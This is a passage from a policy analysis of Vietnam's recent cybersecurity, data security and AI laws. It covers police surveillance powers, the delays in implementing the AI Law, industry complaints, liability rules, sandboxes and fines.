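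Requiring a court order might achieve less in Vietnam than the UN Human Rights Committee's advice implies. The committee warned that the party's influence undermines the independence of the courts, and a judge under that influence is unlikely to refuse the police in a political case. The police would still have to give their reasons to someone outside the ministry, and a defence lawyer might later be able to challenge those reasons.

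### The police ministry's wider reach

The Ministry of Public Security has controlled MobiFone, one of Vietnam's largest mobile operators, since February 2025. The police therefore run a company that must answer their own requests for subscriber data. MobiFone's managers would find it hard to refuse such a request, though the ministry's control does not show that officers look up subscribers without making one.

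The 2025 Cybersecurity Law put the ministry in charge of most other cybersecurity work, except in the areas kept by the defence ministry and the Government Cipher Committee, which handles encryption for state secrets. Article 40 requires operators of information systems to connect their security monitoring to the ministry's national centre or to a provincial one. Under Decree 333, the ministry also monitors the "national cyberspace" as a whole. It must notify a system's operator before it starts monitoring, or within 24 hours of starting in an urgent case, but the decree does not require it to notify the system's users.

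A cybersecurity emergency gives the ministry still more power. Article 20 of the law counts both attacks on important computer systems and online incitement that risks causing riots as emergencies. The prime minister can handle an emergency himself or leave it to the minister of public security, and responses can include suspending online services in an area and disconnecting the country's international gateways. On paper, the minister could therefore suspend online services in a province because of what people there were posting.

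Article 10 of the law also provides for research into a national firewall, and the ministry drafted a firewall standard in early 2026. A firewall can protect against malware and intruders, or it can block foreign websites, as China's does. The article deals with protecting information systems, which suggests the drafters had malware and intruders in mind. But the law's definition of cybersecurity also covers harmful information, and Article 21 allows the police to use technical means to block illegal content. It is too early to call the plan a copy of China's system, but the law would not prevent Vietnam from building a similar one.

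### Cameras and the AI Law

The AI Law exempts defence, security and cipher work, so it does not apply to a network of facial recognition cameras that the police in Hanoi or Ho Chi Minh City use only for security. The law would not require the police to assess the network's risks, register it or ensure human oversight, even if the same technology counted as high-risk in a shopping centre.

The exemption covers only systems with no other use. A city that also used its security cameras to fine drivers for running red lights would find it harder to claim the exemption, unless the authorities treated traffic policing as security work. The Personal Data Protection Law does not close the gap, because it allows the authorities to film people in public places without their consent to protect security and public order.

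### The next government's data law

Chinh's successor, Le Minh Hung, has continued in the same direction. In September 2026 the police ministry was drafting a data law, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam to strengthen data governance for development and competitiveness* (2026). The same month, the National Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, said that Vietnam should not trade security for purely economic gain, according to VOV's *Chủ tịch Quốc hội* (2026). On 20 November the Assembly passed four national security laws, according to Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Kỳ họp thứ 2, Quốc hội khóa XVI* (2026). At the same session it passed a Data Security Law, which will take effect on 1 July 2027, as VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports.

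The law sorts data into five levels by the harm that a leak or other incident could cause. The police ministry will assess systems that hold data in the top two levels, except military and cipher systems. Anyone who develops or uses AI with data at level 3 or above must obtain training data lawfully and guard against data poisoning, the corruption of that training data. If poisoning directly threatens national security, the authorities can demand a correction within 72 hours.

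Much of this is ordinary good practice, as are the bans on stealing and selling data listed in Đại Đoàn Kết's *Nghiêm cấm chiếm đoạt, mua bán, thu thập, xóa hoặc phá hủy* (2026). The article also lists a ban on using data, algorithms or AI to manipulate information in ways that harm national security or social order. Critics are likely to find that wording as open to broad interpretation as the older speech offences.

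The biggest change for foreign companies is that level 5 data, the data that matter most to defence, security and territorial sovereignty, may not leave Vietnam unless the prime minister or another law allows it. By contrast, a company ordered to store data in Vietnam under Decree 333 can still keep a copy elsewhere.

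## Analysts and industry on the pace of lawmaking and the capacity to apply it

Companies also complain that Vietnam writes its digital laws too fast and leaves too much unfinished when they take effect. The AI Law is the clearest example. In late August 2025, the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft it, and the ministry "rushed the draft out" a month later, according to *Vietnam's draft AI Law* (Nguyen and Do, 2025). The public could comment until 20 October. The Assembly passed the law on 10 December, about fifteen weeks after the order to draft it.

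The Assembly passed the AI chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law only about ten weeks before the ministry began writing its replacement. The lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex Do note in an article for Baker McKenzie that the chapter took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Law repealed it on 1 March, 59 days later. Officials said the chapter was only an initial framework, which may well be true, but that doesn't explain why the Assembly could not have waited.

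Most of the detail came after the AI Law had passed, and much of it after Chinh had left office on 7 April.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | The Assembly passes the AI Law |
| 9 February 2026 | The ministry opens a consultation on Decree 142, which contains the criteria for classifying AI systems |
| 1 March 2026 | The AI Law takes effect |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142 takes effect |
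| 30 June 2026 | A deputy prime minister signs Decision 33, the list of high-risk systems |
| 15 August 2026 | Decision 33 takes effect |
| 28 August 2026 | The online portal for notifying the ministry opens |
| 22 December 2026 | Decree 401, on fines in the digital technology industry, is due to take effect |

### How a company classifies its system

Article 9 of the AI Law defines three risk classes (LuatVietnam, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15*, 2025). A high-risk system could do significant damage to life, health, people's rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

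Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service. Providers of medium- or high-risk systems must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the ministry through the portal. A provider that cannot tell which class applies may ask the ministry for guidance.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems an outside body must certify. Providers may assess the rest themselves.

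### Duties without criteria

These duties began on 1 March 2026 for new systems, before the government had issued the final criteria. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* (2026) shows that the ministry had opened its consultation on them only three weeks earlier. The government adopted Decree 142 on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. The government released the final text on 7 May, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), so companies seem to have been subject to the decree for six days before they could read it.

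On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) noted that the high-risk list, the portal and further guidance on conformity assessment were still missing after the decree. Providers of new systems went two months without classification criteria, five and a half months without a high-risk list in force, and six months without a portal.

If a company launched a customer service chatbot in April that callers could mistake for a person, it had to decide whether the chatbot was medium-risk before the criteria existed and notify the ministry through a portal that had not yet been built. Decree 142 included temporary arrangements until the portal opened, but Tilleke & Gibbins found in June that the government had not announced any other formal way to submit a notification.

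Companies whose systems were already running on 1 March were much better off, because the law gave them 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. But that period runs from the date of the law, not the date of the list. When Decision 33 was signed, the operator of an existing traffic control system had eight months left before its deadline of 1 March 2027, and a hospital had 14. That is still reasonable, though less time than the law appeared to allow.

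Decision 33 also fixed part of the problem. According to Báo Đại Đoàn Kết's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), the decision's compliance schedule covers high-risk systems that were operating before 15 August 2026, so a company that launched one in May also gets extra time. The schedule does not help the company with the chatbot, which is not a high-risk system.

The simplest way to avoid the problem would have been to start the duties later than the prohibitions. The European Union did this with its AI Act, from which Vietnam's drafters borrowed the idea of risk classes, applying the prohibitions from February 2025, well before most of the other rules. Chinh's cabinet submitted a bill with one starting date for new systems and left the details to his successor.

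### The companies' objections

Two American lobby groups have complained most prominently about how little time companies were given. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, among others. Its Asia-Pacific policy director, Wong Wai San, said the consultations were too short for companies to analyse the text rigorously, Le reports. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for more time to prepare and warned that companies might otherwise stay out of Vietnam. Its vice president, Jonathan McHale, said rushed implementation in the EU and South Korea had caused uncertainty and forced governments to issue clarifications.

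These groups speak for companies that want fewer duties and more time before they take effect. The calendar supports their argument about timing. The warning about market entry is only a forecast, and Rohit Kumar, who runs a company that helps others build compliant AI systems, told Le that businesses should get used to such rules because most countries will have some within ten years.

Vietnamese technology companies told Le that the draft criteria for high-risk systems could delay their products and burden small start-ups with paperwork. The final list probably relieved many of them. According to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026), 31 of its 46 systems are in transport, including automated traffic signals and vehicles that drive without human oversight. The rest are in ethnic and religious affairs (seven), education (three), healthcare (two), banking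 (two) and litigation (one).

The prime minister's list of high-risk AI systems has two healthcare entries, both for surgical robots, so it leaves out software that reads X-rays. It also has no section on employment, although Nong described recruitment as a high-risk use in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The narrow list helps start-ups but gives job applicants little protection. Since Decree 142 ties the high-risk class to the list, a program that rejects applicants would probably count as low-risk unless applicants could mistake it for a person.

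Decree 142 helps small companies in other ways. Tilleke & Gibbins list internal tools, office software and games among the systems that may fall outside the two higher risk classes. A company that has already written an impact assessment under the personal data law can use that assessment in place of the AI file or as part of it.

Educational start-ups have more reason to worry. The list covers systems that teach the school curriculum using data sources that Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) describes as "uncontrolled". Most language models are trained on the open web, so the list might cover tutoring apps built on them.

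### What the law left to decrees

Lawyers object more to how little the law says about the duties it imposes than to the number of duties. Le and Do of Baker McKenzie found that the law left later rules to set the details of risk classification, the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, the workings of the portal and the size of fines. Foreign companies also had to wait to learn what kind of local contact point they needed. Providers of systems that require outside certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, not just a contact point. Tilleke & Gibbins say Decree 142 does not clarify how far this requirement applies to services provided from abroad.

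Le and Do acknowledge that leaving details to decrees has advantages, since the prime minister can change a list faster than the Assembly can amend a law. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, told Le that the government left the law broad on purpose and will update the high-risk criteria every year. He was less confident that this would be fast enough, saying that "whether we can actually catch up is another matter."

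The law itself sets no timetable for updating the list, but the list describes uses of AI, such as granting credit, more than particular technologies, so a better model would not necessarily make it obsolete. An unforeseen harmful use would stay off the list until the next revision.

The government responds to the complaint about consultation by saying it held several rounds with AI companies, industry groups, research institutes and foreign experts. Industry had little time but still had some influence on the text. The draft law dropped its category of "unacceptable-risk" systems, and MLex reports that the final decree relaxed the deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies now have 72 hours to make a first report in urgent cases and five working days in other serious ones.

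### Who pays for damage

Kumar describes the AI Law's liability rules as fault-based, meaning that the party at fault pays for the damage, and contrasts them with the EU's focus on harm. This is right for most cases, but Article 29 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims for damage it causes even if everyone followed the rules. The only exceptions are damage caused entirely by the victim's deliberate actions, and emergencies or events beyond anyone's control.

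A hospital whose surgical robot injured a patient would therefore have to pay even if the staff had made no mistake. It could recover the money from the manufacturer only if the two had agreed to that. A large hospital could probably insist on such an agreement, but a small clinic buying from a foreign company might not be able to.

The rule is much better for patients, who would otherwise have to prove that someone was at fault. Nong points out that this is hard when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. People harmed by medium- and low-risk systems still face that difficulty. The law only encourages companies to buy insurance, while Nong suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for high-risk systems.

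It is also unclear who is responsible when a user tricks a chatbot into doing something illegal. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that the AI company could be liable. Lam thought that the user, not OpenAI, would be responsible for illegal content made with ChatGPT, as long as any deepfakes were correctly labeled.

### Five months for a cybersecurity law

The Ministry of Public Security also used a fast-track procedure for the Cybersecurity Law. It opened a 20-day public comment period on 26 June 2025, and most of that period had passed by the time the Assembly's standing committee put the bill on the legislative agenda on 10 July. The Assembly passed it five months later. The 2018 law took nearly two years and had two months of public comment, according to *The Quiet Passing of Việt Nam’s 2025 Cybersecurity Law*, an article in The Vietnamese that is highly critical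 of both laws.

The comparison is slightly unfair. The ministry first proposed the new law in April 2025, so the process took eight months, and it was merging two existing laws. But eight months is still little more than a third of the time the 2018 law took, and the new law gave the police more power.

The public had more time to respond in 2018 but still had little influence. People protested in several provinces in the days before the vote, and the Assembly still passed the law with 87% of deputies in favour. Tens of thousands then signed a petition asking the president not to promulgate it, but it took effect anyway. In 2025, *The Vietnamese* found no protests or petitions. The short notice may partly explain this, and the rise in prosecutions for online criticism may explain more. A longer consultation would probably have helped companies, whose objections are often technical, more than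 it would have helped critics of the police.

The Assembly was also short of time, with 49 bills before it in the session that passed both laws, after passing 34 in the previous one. The Vietnamese, drawing on an article in the magazine Luật Khoa, reports that Tran Thanh Man, the Assembly's chairman, criticised Chinh's government for pressing deputies to legislate at this speed. If this second-hand report is accurate, it is strong evidence for the critics, because Man signed the laws and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

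### Whether the ministries can do the work

There is little evidence about whether the government can apply these laws. Nong doubts that regulators have the expertise, money and coordination to oversee increasingly sophisticated AI, but gives no figures for staff or budgets. These doubts deserve some weight because they come from the People's Security Academy, which trains police officers, rather than from an opponent of the government.

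The delays are indirect evidence of a shortage. The Ministry of Science and Technology had to write the law, draft the decree and build the portal while it was absorbing the Ministry of Information and Communications. The merger may have slowed the ministry down, but the workload alone could explain the delays. Decree 142 has 46 articles, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), and the government adopted it less than three months after opening the consultation.

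The law reduces the burden on officials by letting companies classify their own systems. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that the portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation when a provider submits a notification, so no official has to approve a system before its launch. However, a company that misclassifies a system may not find out until an inspection or an accident.

Inspections will require people who understand AI systems. Under the law, the ministry inspects high-risk systems periodically and checks medium-risk ones through reports, sample tests or independent assessors. The law also relies on outside bodies to certify the systems on the prime minister's certification list. It is unclear how many bodies in Vietnam could do this, and a shortage would delay companies that are ready to comply.

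### Sandboxes and support

The government has also responded to the complaint about burdens with a sandbox, which lets companies test AI systems under official supervision with some legal requirements reduced or lifted. A company applies for a certificate that sets the location, length and scale of the test. Depending on the case, the application goes to a provincial government, the Ministry of Public Security or another ministry. Few provinces are likely to have specialists who can judge a trial of generative AI.

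Sandboxes give companies limited protection. Tran Anh Tu, deputy director of the science ministry's AI department, said in October 2026 that participants remain liable in some circumstances and must keep to the conditions of their certificate. In Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026), he adds that passing a trial does not give a company the right to launch its product. But under Article 21 of the AI Law, the authorities may accept the results as a conformity assessment or use them to reduce the company's later duties, which could be worth more to a start-up than the trial itself.

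The law helps small companies with compliance costs and offers them free sample documents, training, and vouchers for computing power and data. Lam urged start-ups to look at this support and not only at the risk classes. The National AI Development Fund is meant to give start-ups priority and may accept the risk that projects fail, but the law does not specify the fund's size. Even if the fund is small, the sample documents and self-assessment tools could help because they address the paperwork that start-ups complained about.

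### Fines at the end of the year

The portal finally opened on 28 August. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) reports that the portal accepts notifications, sandbox applications and incident reports, and publishes how the authorities have dealt with violations. Outsiders should therefore be able to follow enforcement if the ministry keeps the portal up to date.

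Fines will come later still. Decree 401 caps them at 100 million dong (about $3,800) for individuals and 200 million dong (about $7,600) for organisations in the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Báo Văn Hóa's report on the decree, *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), is filed under AI violations, among other subjects, which suggests that the caps apply to at least some breaches of the AI Law. If so, companies will have had duties for almost ten months before these fines take effect. The government has also issued Decree 415, which sets penalties for breaching sandbox rules, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) reported in November.

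Because the fines came late, the authorities are less likely to have punished companies for misjudging rules that did not yet exist. The rush probably harmed companies mainly through uncertainty and legal fees. A fine of $7,600 would hurt a five-person start-up but be trivial for Google. Since 1 March, the law has also allowed the authorities to order the suspension of an AI system, which is a much stronger sanction against a large foreign company.
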